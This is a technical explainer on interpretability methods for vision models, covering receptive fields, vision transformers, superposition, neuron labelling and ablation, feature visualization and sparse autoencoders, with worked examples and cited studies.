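# Decomposing vision models into features: neurons, sparse autoencoders, circuits, and what they miss

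## Features, images and the question of wholes

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes something from it, such as a label or an estimate of depth. It has many layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The numbers a layer produces for a given image are the model's activation at that layer. Training sets the weights that produce these numbers, so nobody chooses what the numbers stand for. Interpretability researchers try to recover their meaning afterwards by breaking activations into features, each of which should stand for something a person can name, such as a curve, fur or a wheel.

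Researchers decompose vision models in three main ways. They study individual neurons, train sparse autoencoders, and trace circuits. Sparse autoencoders are small extra networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Circuits are the connections through which earlier features produce later ones.

Curves, fur and wheels each occupy some spot in a picture, but other properties, such as how the parts are arranged, do not. If you cut a photograph of a face into squares and shuffle them, the eyes, nose and mouth are still there, but they no longer form a face. A person sees the difference at once. A list of the model's features may or may not show it, depending partly on how the model handles space.

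### Convolutional networks

An image reaches the model as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights, often covering 3 × 3 positions. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and usually sets negative results to zero. The results form a new grid, the filter's activation map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs. One filter applied at every position counts as one neuron, or channel.

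The weights in a filter have positions, so a filter can be selective for layout. Suppose an early layer has a channel for eyes and a channel for mouths. A later filter can put positive weights on the eye channel in its upper rows and on the mouth channel in its lower rows. It will respond more strongly to an intact face than to most scrambled versions if it is large enough to cover both the eyes and the mouth.

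How much fits depends on the receptive field, which *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines as the size of the input region that produces a feature. If a network has $L$ layers in a single chain, with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$ (the step by which the filter moves), the width of this region is

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

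Three layers of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 give a region 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the width rises to 11. In deep networks, the region gradually grows to cover most of the image, but the formula gives only its maximum size. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that pixels near the centre of the region often have far more influence than those near its edge, so only a fraction of the region matters in practice. The location where a feature is active in a convolutional network is therefore a fair guide to what activated it, at least in the earlier layers.

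### Vision transformers

That guide is much weaker in the vision transformer, an architecture that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector with a learned linear map. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image. The result is a patch token, which the model updates at every layer. The model also has a class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch and whose final state usually represents the whole image.

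*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels. The model divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. With one class token and four register tokens (explained below), the activation at a layer consists of 261 vectors of 768 numbers each.

Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the update. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors and $d$ is the length of a key, the operation is

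$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\right)V .$$

The softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one, so the output for each token is a weighted average of values from the whole image. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their contributions. The model then adds the result to the old token (a residual connection). A small network processes each token separately before the next round of attention.

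A single attention layer can carry information from one corner of the image to the opposite one, while a stack of small filters needs many layers to do this. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the transformers examined, some heads already drew on distant patches in the lowest layers, and all of them did in the highest layers.

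After a few layers of attention, a patch token carries information from far outside its patch. The token for the square with the left eye may hold information about the mouth or the background. Raghu and colleagues found that tokens still depend strongly on their own patch because of the residual connections, and *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) likewise describes tokens that draw mainly on their own patch and only slightly on others. A token's information is therefore mostly local, but the share that comes from the rest of the image varies with the layer and the model.

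An activation map and an effective receptive field can highlight different parts of an image for the same feature. The map shows where the feature is active, while the effective receptive field shows which parts of the image cause that activity, and these may be elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, warn that the patch with the highest activation may only co-occur with the cause. For example, a feature could be active on the left eye because of the mouth.

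*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) points out that a transformer block on its own ignores the order of the patches. Without position embeddings, the intact face and the scrambled face would therefore leave the class token in exactly the same state, as long as the cuts followed the patch grid. The model can only use the arrangement of patches by combining position embeddings with attention.

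In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues later noticed that large, well-trained models reuse a few patch tokens to store information about the whole image. These tokens have unusually large norms (the norm is the length of the vector) and hold little about their own patch. They mostly sit on plain background, where a patch resembles its neighbours and little is lost by overwriting it. In the photograph of the face, a patch of blank wall might carry information about who or what is in front of it. Darcet and colleagues added spare tokens, called registers, to the input for this purpose, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the behaviour to a small set of neurons and describes a way to add registers to a finished model without retraining it.

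Registers clean up the patch tokens, but they may also move whole-image information further from them. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises the possibility that the class token then draws on the registers rather than on the patches. Decomposing only the patch tokens of such a model leaves out any information in the other vectors.

### Features, neurons and directions

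The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but a model may use properties that humans do not yet know. They prefer to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admit this is slightly circular. In practice, researchers use the word for a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space.

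An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and each neuron is one axis of that space. A direction is any fixed combination of axes. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ This sum is linear, but the strengths can depend on the pixels in very complicated ways. Representing features as directions suits a neural network because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in a single step.

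It would be most convenient if each neuron represented one feature. There is some reason to hope for this in layers that apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, because this distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. The running sum that a transformer passes from layer to layer has no such special axes, and Elhage and colleagues see no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

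Even where the axes are special, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A strong activation does not show which of these is in the image.

Superposition is the leading explanation. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues give a small example in which five features share two dimensions and point to the corners of a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each neighbouring direction is about 0.31, even though the neighbouring features are absent. A threshold can remove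 this interference. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together with strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62, so a threshold can no longer separate the active features from the absent one.

Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Having many dimensions also helps. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, and these interfere very little with each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

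*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are different. If two features lie along the diagonals of a space with two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the features are orthogonal and don't outnumber the neurons. Rotating the axes would separate these features, whereas under superposition no choice of $d$ axes can separate all the features.

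The linear representation hypothesis turns this picture into a general claim about activations. In the version that Fel and colleagues state, an activation $a$ with $d$ numbers equals $zD$. Here $D$ is a dictionary of $c$ directions, known as atoms, and $z$ is the code, the list of strengths with which the atoms are used. Three conditions apply:

- There are far more atoms than dimensions ($c \gg d$).
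- The atoms are nearly perpendicular. Each has length 1, and for every pair $|D_i \cdot D_j| \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
- Few atoms are active at once. At most $k$ entries of $z$ differ from zero, and $k \ll c$.

Fel and colleagues chose a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for the 768 dimensions of their DINOv2 model and allowed 8 atoms to be active per token. If the hypothesis holds, explaining a layer means finding the right dictionary, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding it.

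A dictionary could satisfy all three conditions and still consist of atoms that nobody can name, because none of the conditions requires its atoms to be understandable to people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that many statements of the hypothesis promise human-readable concepts, but the conditions are at most necessary for that, not sufficient.

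The conditions do not mention arrangement either. If a single vector, such as the class token, were the sum of an eye atom, a nose atom and a mouth atom, it would be identical for the intact and the scrambled face, because addition ignores order. The hypothesis can still accommodate the difference. The dictionary may contain an atom for "face with its parts in place", or atoms such as "eye in the upper left". Alternatively, the layout may survive in the patch tokens, because each token has its own code and the eye atom is active at one token and the mouth atom at another. It is easy to confuse these possibilities when claiming that features capture, or miss, the whole.

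### What "capturing the whole" can mean

Such a claim can be about at least three things: a feature's reach, its sensitivity to arrangement, or what the full set of features preserves.

A feature has long reach if it depends on distant parts of the image. For example, a feature that is active on the left eye has long reach if covering the chin weakens it. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call a similar property information scope, and observe that a feature's name does not reveal it, since a feature labelled "dog" may gather evidence from the whole animal or respond to a bit of fur. To establish reach, a researcher has to find which parts of the image cause the activation. An activation map cannot show this, for the reasons given above.

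A feature is sensitive to arrangement if it responds to where the parts are relative to one another, and not only to their presence. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) calls processing "configural" when the exact arrangement of parts matters. A feature can have reach without being sensitive to arrangement. For example, a feature that is active whenever the image contains two eyes and a mouth, anywhere, depends on the whole picture but responds equally to both versions of the face. Olah and colleagues raised this possibility when they remarked that a network could detect dog heads by looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The "roaring face" feature that Han and colleagues describe needs eyes and a nose together, which is good evidence of reach but doesn't show whether the eyes must be above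 the nose. Sensitivity to arrangement doesn't imply reach either, since a feature for an eyebrow above an eye is sensitive to arrangement within a very small area.

Testing whether a feature is sensitive to the arrangement of parts requires images with the same parts in different arrangements. But cutting a face into squares and scrambling them creates new edges where the squares meet, and a feature may respond to those edges rather than to the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues reduce this problem by using sets of squares that form one recognisable object in one order and a different object in another.

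Whether features preserve a model's ability to use the arrangement of parts is a question about the whole dictionary. It can be tested only on a model that has this ability, such as one that distinguishes an intact face from a scrambled one. A researcher replaces the model's activations with sums of dictionary atoms and lets the model continue from there. If the model still distinguishes the two images, the features have preserved the ability. If it doesn't, some of what it needed was in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the sum fails to reproduce.

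Examining features one at a time cannot show whether a dictionary preserves the information the model uses. A dictionary may lose most of that information even if several of its atoms are sensitive to arrangement. It may also lose nothing without any such atom, if the eye and mouth atoms are active at the right tokens and a later attention layer computes their relative positions. A search through the individual features would then find only parts, although the model, running on those same features, could still distinguish a face from a jumble of its parts.

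## Reading single neurons

The oldest way to decompose a vision model is to treat each neuron as a candidate feature and find out what makes it active. Neuroscientists had long studied brain cells this way. In 1962, for example, Hubel and Wiesel sorted cells in the cat's visual cortex into simple and complex ones. Artificial neurons are easier to study because a researcher can record every neuron on every image and compute how each pixel affects each neuron.

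### Collecting top images

The simplest method is to run a large set of images through the model, rank them by the neuron's activation and look at the top-ranked images. In a convolutional network, the researcher reduces the neuron's activation map to one number, such as its mean or maximum, before ranking the images. Highlighting the positions with the highest values shows where in each image the neuron is active. If the top images all contain table lamps and the highlighted regions cover the lamps, "table lamp" is a reasonable first guess at what the neuron responds to.

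A label based on a neuron's top images may still be wrong, because different things appear together in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so the labels "beaks", "claws" and "blue sky" would fit them equally well.

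The top images also cover only a small part of the neuron's activation range. A neuron might respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) therefore divides the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and samples images from each.

### Synthesising an image

Feature visualization is meant to avoid the problem of co-occurrence by building an image from scratch. Erhan and colleagues proposed it in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised it in 2017. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation, keeping the model's weights fixed. Ideally, the final image contains only what activates the neuron, so the image for a feather neuron should show feathers without a bird.

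If nothing else constrains the pixels, the result often looks like noise to a person, even though it activates the neuron strongly. Researchers therefore add regularisers, which are extra terms or operations that steer the search towards readable images. For a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a typical objective is

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\bar a(t(x_i))\big]-\lambda R(x_i)\Big)+\mu\, D(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

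Here $\bar a$ is the neuron's mean activation over all positions. The transformation $t$ shifts or rotates the image slightly at random, so a pattern scores well only if it still activates the neuron after such changes. $R$ penalises unnatural images, for example those with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. $D$ rewards differences between the images in the batch, which may then show more than one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance between these terms.

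These weights affect the resulting images. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) did not carry over to other models, and that the best diversity weight could differ between two neurons in the same layer. For each neuron, they searched for the largest weight at which the synthetic images still activated it at least as strongly as any natural image did. They excluded vision transformers from this part of their work because the standard procedure produced no coherent images for them.

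### Scoring neurons against labels

Top images and visualizations both leave the naming to a person's eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a score. They assembled Broden, a set of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. The method has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the activation map of neuron $k$.
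2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole data set.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and keep the pixels that reach the threshold. Call this region $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare it with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry the label $c$, by adding up over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

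This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The neuron gets the label with the highest ratio and counts as a detector if that ratio exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's regions cover 5,000 pixels in total, the label "wheel" covers 8,000, and 1,000 pixels belong to both. The union has 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the score is 1,000 / 12,000, or about 0.083. The neuron counts as a wheel detector even though four fifths of the pixels in its regions are outside the wheels.

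The threshold is low because a neuron's region covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a label covers 5% of pixels, even a neuron active only on those pixels cannot score above 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks compared. Still, calling a neuron a "wheel detector" means only that "wheel" fits it better than the other labels.

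Human raters checked the labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to classify scenes. People had found 194 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer interpretable. For these neurons, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. Part of the shortfall comes from the method's fixed vocabulary and part from real ambiguity. For example, people labelled one neuron "windows", while the method chose "chequered".

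Later methods name neurons without a fixed set of labelled regions. MILAN, by Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), learns from human descriptions of image regions and writes a phrase for each neuron, favouring phrases specific to the regions that activate it most over phrases that would suit any image. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng (2022), uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For each word in a long list, CLIP-Dissect compares how well CLIP matches the word to many images with how strongly the neuron responds to those images, then picks the word with the most similar pattern. These names still describe what the neuron's images have in common, so it is still hard to tell whether a neuron detects feathers or birds.

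### What the neurons turned out to detect

In the networks that Bau and colleagues studied in 2017, detectors for colours and textures dominated the lower layers, while detectors for objects and parts were more common in the higher ones. Networks trained to classify scenes contained more distinct detectors than those trained to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising several things in it. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

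*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar analysis to VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network's training labels covered only scenes, such as runways and hangars, but one neuron matched airplanes with an overlap score of 0.09. Although this overlap seems low, a simple threshold on the neuron's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects in new images with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

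Bau and colleagues tested whether random directions in activation space look as meaningful as single neurons. They rotated the 256 axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random and scored the new axes as if they were neurons. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, even though the rotation destroys no information, since a later layer can reverse it. The neurons of this layer are therefore much easier to name than random directions, but a deliberate search might find directions that are easier still.

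*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP's image model that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider", and to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings. Neuroscientists had earlier found cells in the human brain that respond to a particular person across different pictures. Because CLIP's neurons also respond to writing, the model may classify an apple as an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

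### Do selective neurons matter?

A neuron that is easy to name may still make little difference to what the model does. The usual test is ablation, in which the researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero and measures how much worse the model performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the damage from ablation with each neuron's class selectivity,

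$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activation on all other classes. A neuron with means of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a neuron that is active on a single class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing the most selective neurons did not do the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so selective neurons in that network tended to matter less. In a larger network for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, selective neurons mattered no more than others. The researchers concluded that methods built around highly selective neurons may be misleading, but noted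 that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as fur.

They measured damage by the model's performance over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ablated a neuron for beds in a network that classifies 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. When they measured damage by the worst-affected class, selective neurons did matter more.

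Small groups of neurons have even clearer effects. Bau and colleagues (2020) removed the four neurons most important for recognising ski resorts. These neurons detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy on the ski-resort test fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would score 50%. Removing the 20 most important neurons lowered it to 53.5%, but removing the other 492 instead left it at 77.7%.

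These results show that trained networks use their selective neurons, but not that networks need such neurons to perform well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by rewarding or penalising class selectivity during training. In one network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and nearly to zero with a loss of about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. A network can evidently spread information about a class over many neurons, in which case looking for one neuron per class will reveal little.

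### When a visualization misleads

The synthetic image produced by feature visualization may reveal nothing about how a neuron behaves on real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks with misleading visualizations. One of their neurons responds to feathers in natural images, but its visualization shows a doughnut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes natural images from synthetic ones. The surrounding circuit passes on the signal from an existing feather neuron when the image is natural and from a doughnut neuron when it is synthetic, so gradient ascent produces a doughnut.

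Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and could make its neurons' visualizations show any pattern they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay inactive on natural images but become active during visualization. It gave all 512 neurons in a layer of another network nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

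This requires someone to tamper with the model, so it matters mainly when an auditor relies on visualizations of a model that another party supplies. The same team looked for a related problem in ordinary networks by testing last-layer neurons in an unaltered InceptionV1. Each of these neurons stands for a known class, so a good visualization for "cat" should activate roughly the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations were about as similar to those for unrelated classes as to those for cats. Similarity rose only in the last third, so the synthetic image reaches the right output through different intermediate activations. This is strong evidence against assuming that such images show how a network processes photographs, but it comes from last-layer neurons in one network and does not show how badly visualizations of middle layers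 mislead.

Better regularisers cannot remove the difficulty entirely. A visualization approximates the input at which a neuron's activation is highest, and two functions can share their highest and lowest points while differing almost everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing both extremes does not guarantee that one can predict even whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Many real neurons may still be predictable from their extremes, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations together with natural images to explore a model, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

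### How well people can read neurons

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much people learn from these methods. They sampled 84 neurons from each of nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The models included vision transformers and versions of CLIP trained on 400 million images. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were natural for some participants and synthetic for others. After quality checks, 76,000 answers remained.

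With natural images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images helped less in every model tested with them. Neurons were no easier to read in larger models or in models trained on more data, and no model did better than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old. The study was designed to detect differences of ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller gains from scale.

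The 80% overstates how well people understood the neurons. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's range, so a participant could match them by colour or background without any idea of the feature. For two of the models, the experimenters repeated the test with less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and with synthetic references people did little better than guessing. Neurons that were easy to read in the first test were not reliably easy to read in the harder one. People had learned something about the extremes of a neuron's behaviour and much less about the rest.

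Since then, much of the field has moved from neurons to learned directions. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as a central challenge and sparse autoencoders as a response. Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder to InceptionV1, where one neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features, plus a weaker double-curve feature. Another neuron, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. These are selected examples, not a systematic comparison. Gorton still uses natural images and feature visualization to interpret the new features, so the weaknesses of those methods remain.

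### A whole dog or its fur

If one neuron responds to a dog with its parts in the right places and another responds to dog fur, photographs of dogs will activate both most strongly. Highlighting the positions where each neuron is active may not distinguish them, because in a late layer both can be active across the dog's body.

Network Dissection could label both neurons "dog", since the fur lies on the dog. Its vocabulary also leaves out arrangement. Bau and colleagues dropped words such as "left" and "top" when they merged the labels, so a "left front cat leg" counts as "cat" and "leg". Ablation can also fail to distinguish the two neurons, because removing either one could make the model worse at recognising dogs.

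A visualization can be more informative. A sheet of fur with no dog would suggest that texture is enough to activate the neuron. But an image crowded with eyes and snouts is hard to interpret, because the objective averages over positions, which rewards repeating a pattern across the picture. Such an image activates the neuron strongly, but it doesn't show whether the parts have to be in order.

Drawings like those that activate CLIP's multimodal neurons help narrow down what a neuron responds to. A line drawing of a dog has contours but no fur, so a neuron that responds to it as strongly as to a photograph cannot depend on fur alone. But the neuron may be responding to the dog's ears, legs and tail, regardless of how they are arranged. To rule that out, researchers need images with the same parts rearranged, which are rarely among the images that activate a neuron most strongly.

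## Sparse autoencoders on vision models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions in a vision model's activations that are meant to be easier to name than single neurons. It trains on millions of these activations while the vision model's weights stay fixed.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation $a$ with $d$ numbers into a code $z$ with $c$ numbers, one for each atom. The decoder then adds up the atoms, each multiplied by its entry in the code:

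$$z = \sigma\big((a-b)W + e\big), \qquad \hat a = zD + b .$$

The matrix $W$ holds the encoder's weights, and the rows of $D$ are the atoms. The learned offset $b$ is usually close to a typical activation, so the code describes how the current activation differs from $b$. The offset $e$ shifts the entries of the code. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, including all negative ones, so the decoder can add atoms but not subtract them.

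Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $e$ in small steps to reduce a loss, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The penalty $S(z)$ grows as the code becomes less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without pressure towards sparsity, a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions could reproduce every activation perfectly with meaningless atoms. The loss uses no labels, so a person has to name the atoms afterwards, usually from the images on which each one is most active.

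Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three atoms of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-1/2, \sqrt3/2)$ and $(-1/2, -\sqrt3/2)$. The activation is $(0.9, 0.1)$, the offsets are zero, and the code may use only one atom. If the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom, the results are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. The code keeps only the largest, so it is $(0.9, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $(0.9, 0)$. The error is $(0, 0.1)$, with a squared length of 0.01. The activation's squared length is 0.82, so the code loses about 1.2% of it.

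For a whole data set, researchers usually report

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean activation. This is the share of the variance that the reconstructions explain. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 0.

### Enforcing sparsity

Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, in which $S(z)$ is the sum of the code's entries. The penalty pushes small entries to zero, but it also shrinks large ones. In the example, the best strength $s$ for the first atom minimises $(0.9-s)^2 + 0.01 + \lambda s$, which gives $s = 0.9 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the strength falls to 0.8 and the loss of squared length doubles to 2.4%, although the code still uses the same atom.

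Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that making an atom longer and its strength smaller lowers the L1 penalty without changing their product. The usual way to prevent this is to fix every atom's length at 1. Gorton instead let the lengths vary and multiplied each strength by its atom's length.

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and the surviving entries don't shrink. But every activation gets the same number of atoms, whether it comes from an empty sky or a crowded street. Some atoms may never be selected. These dead atoms get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so they cannot improve. TopK SAEs therefore usually add an auxiliary loss that trains a group of dead atoms, often 512, to reconstruct the remaining error.

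Choosing $k$ involves a trade-off between better reconstruction and more coherent atoms. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 atoms on whole-image embeddings. For CLIP on ImageNet, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 increased $R^2$ from 0.775 to 0.873. The average monosemanticity score, which measures how alike an atom's most strongly activating images are, fell from 0.498 to 0.424. For a vision transformer trained with labels, $R^2$ rose from 0.776 to 0.839 and monosemanticity fell from 0.346 to 0.155.

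Some of that incoherence is avoidable. When Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on the entries that TopK discards, monosemanticity at $k = 32$ in the same transformer rose from 0.346 to 0.474, while $R^2$ stayed at about 0.78. So two SAEs with the same number of active atoms can reconstruct equally well but differ considerably in how readable their atoms are.

BatchTopK lets the number of atoms vary between activations. For a batch of $n$ activations, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across all their codes. Suppose $k = 1$, and a batch has two activations, the first with code entries of 0.9 and 0.6 and the second with 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.3, whereas BatchTopK keeps 0.9 and 0.6, leaving the second activation with no atoms. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so an image's code doesn't depend on the other images processed with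 it.

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on two language models, where it reconstructed activations better than TopK with the same average number of active atoms. BatchTopK used a single atom for some activations and more than 80 for others. The researchers did not measure how readable the atoms were, but expected them to be about as readable as TopK's. Vision researchers have since adopted the method.

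### Changing the dictionary or the encoder

A Matryoshka SAE orders the atoms in its dictionary, unlike L1, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. It divides the dictionary into groups and applies the reconstruction loss to the first group alone, then to the first two together, and so on up to the full dictionary. The first group has few atoms, so it can reconstruct the input well only if they describe broad, common properties, which leaves the details to later groups. *CFM* (2026) uses this design with BatchTopK for patch features derived from CLIP. Its 8,192 atoms form six groups, with about 65 atoms in the first and more than half the dictionary in the last. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also proposes a Matryoshka SAE for CLIP, citing the shrinkage caused by L1 and the fixed number of active atoms per input in TopK.

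To make the dictionary reproducible, archetypal SAEs restrict where its atoms can lie. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same SAE on the same DINOv2 activations several times, changing only the random seed. They matched the atoms of each pair of dictionaries as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarities, so identical dictionaries would score 1. TopK SAEs scored only 0.54. The researchers took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the atoms persist from run to run and half are new. The average could also be 0.54 if every atom shifted somewhat between runs.

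An archetypal SAE builds each atom as a weighted average of real activations. The weights are positive and sum to one, so every atom lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be too expensive, so the researchers first reduced them to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance away from its average:

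$$D = SC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda \rVert^2 \le \delta .$$

The rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, $S$ contains the averaging weights, and $\Lambda$ is the permitted deviation.

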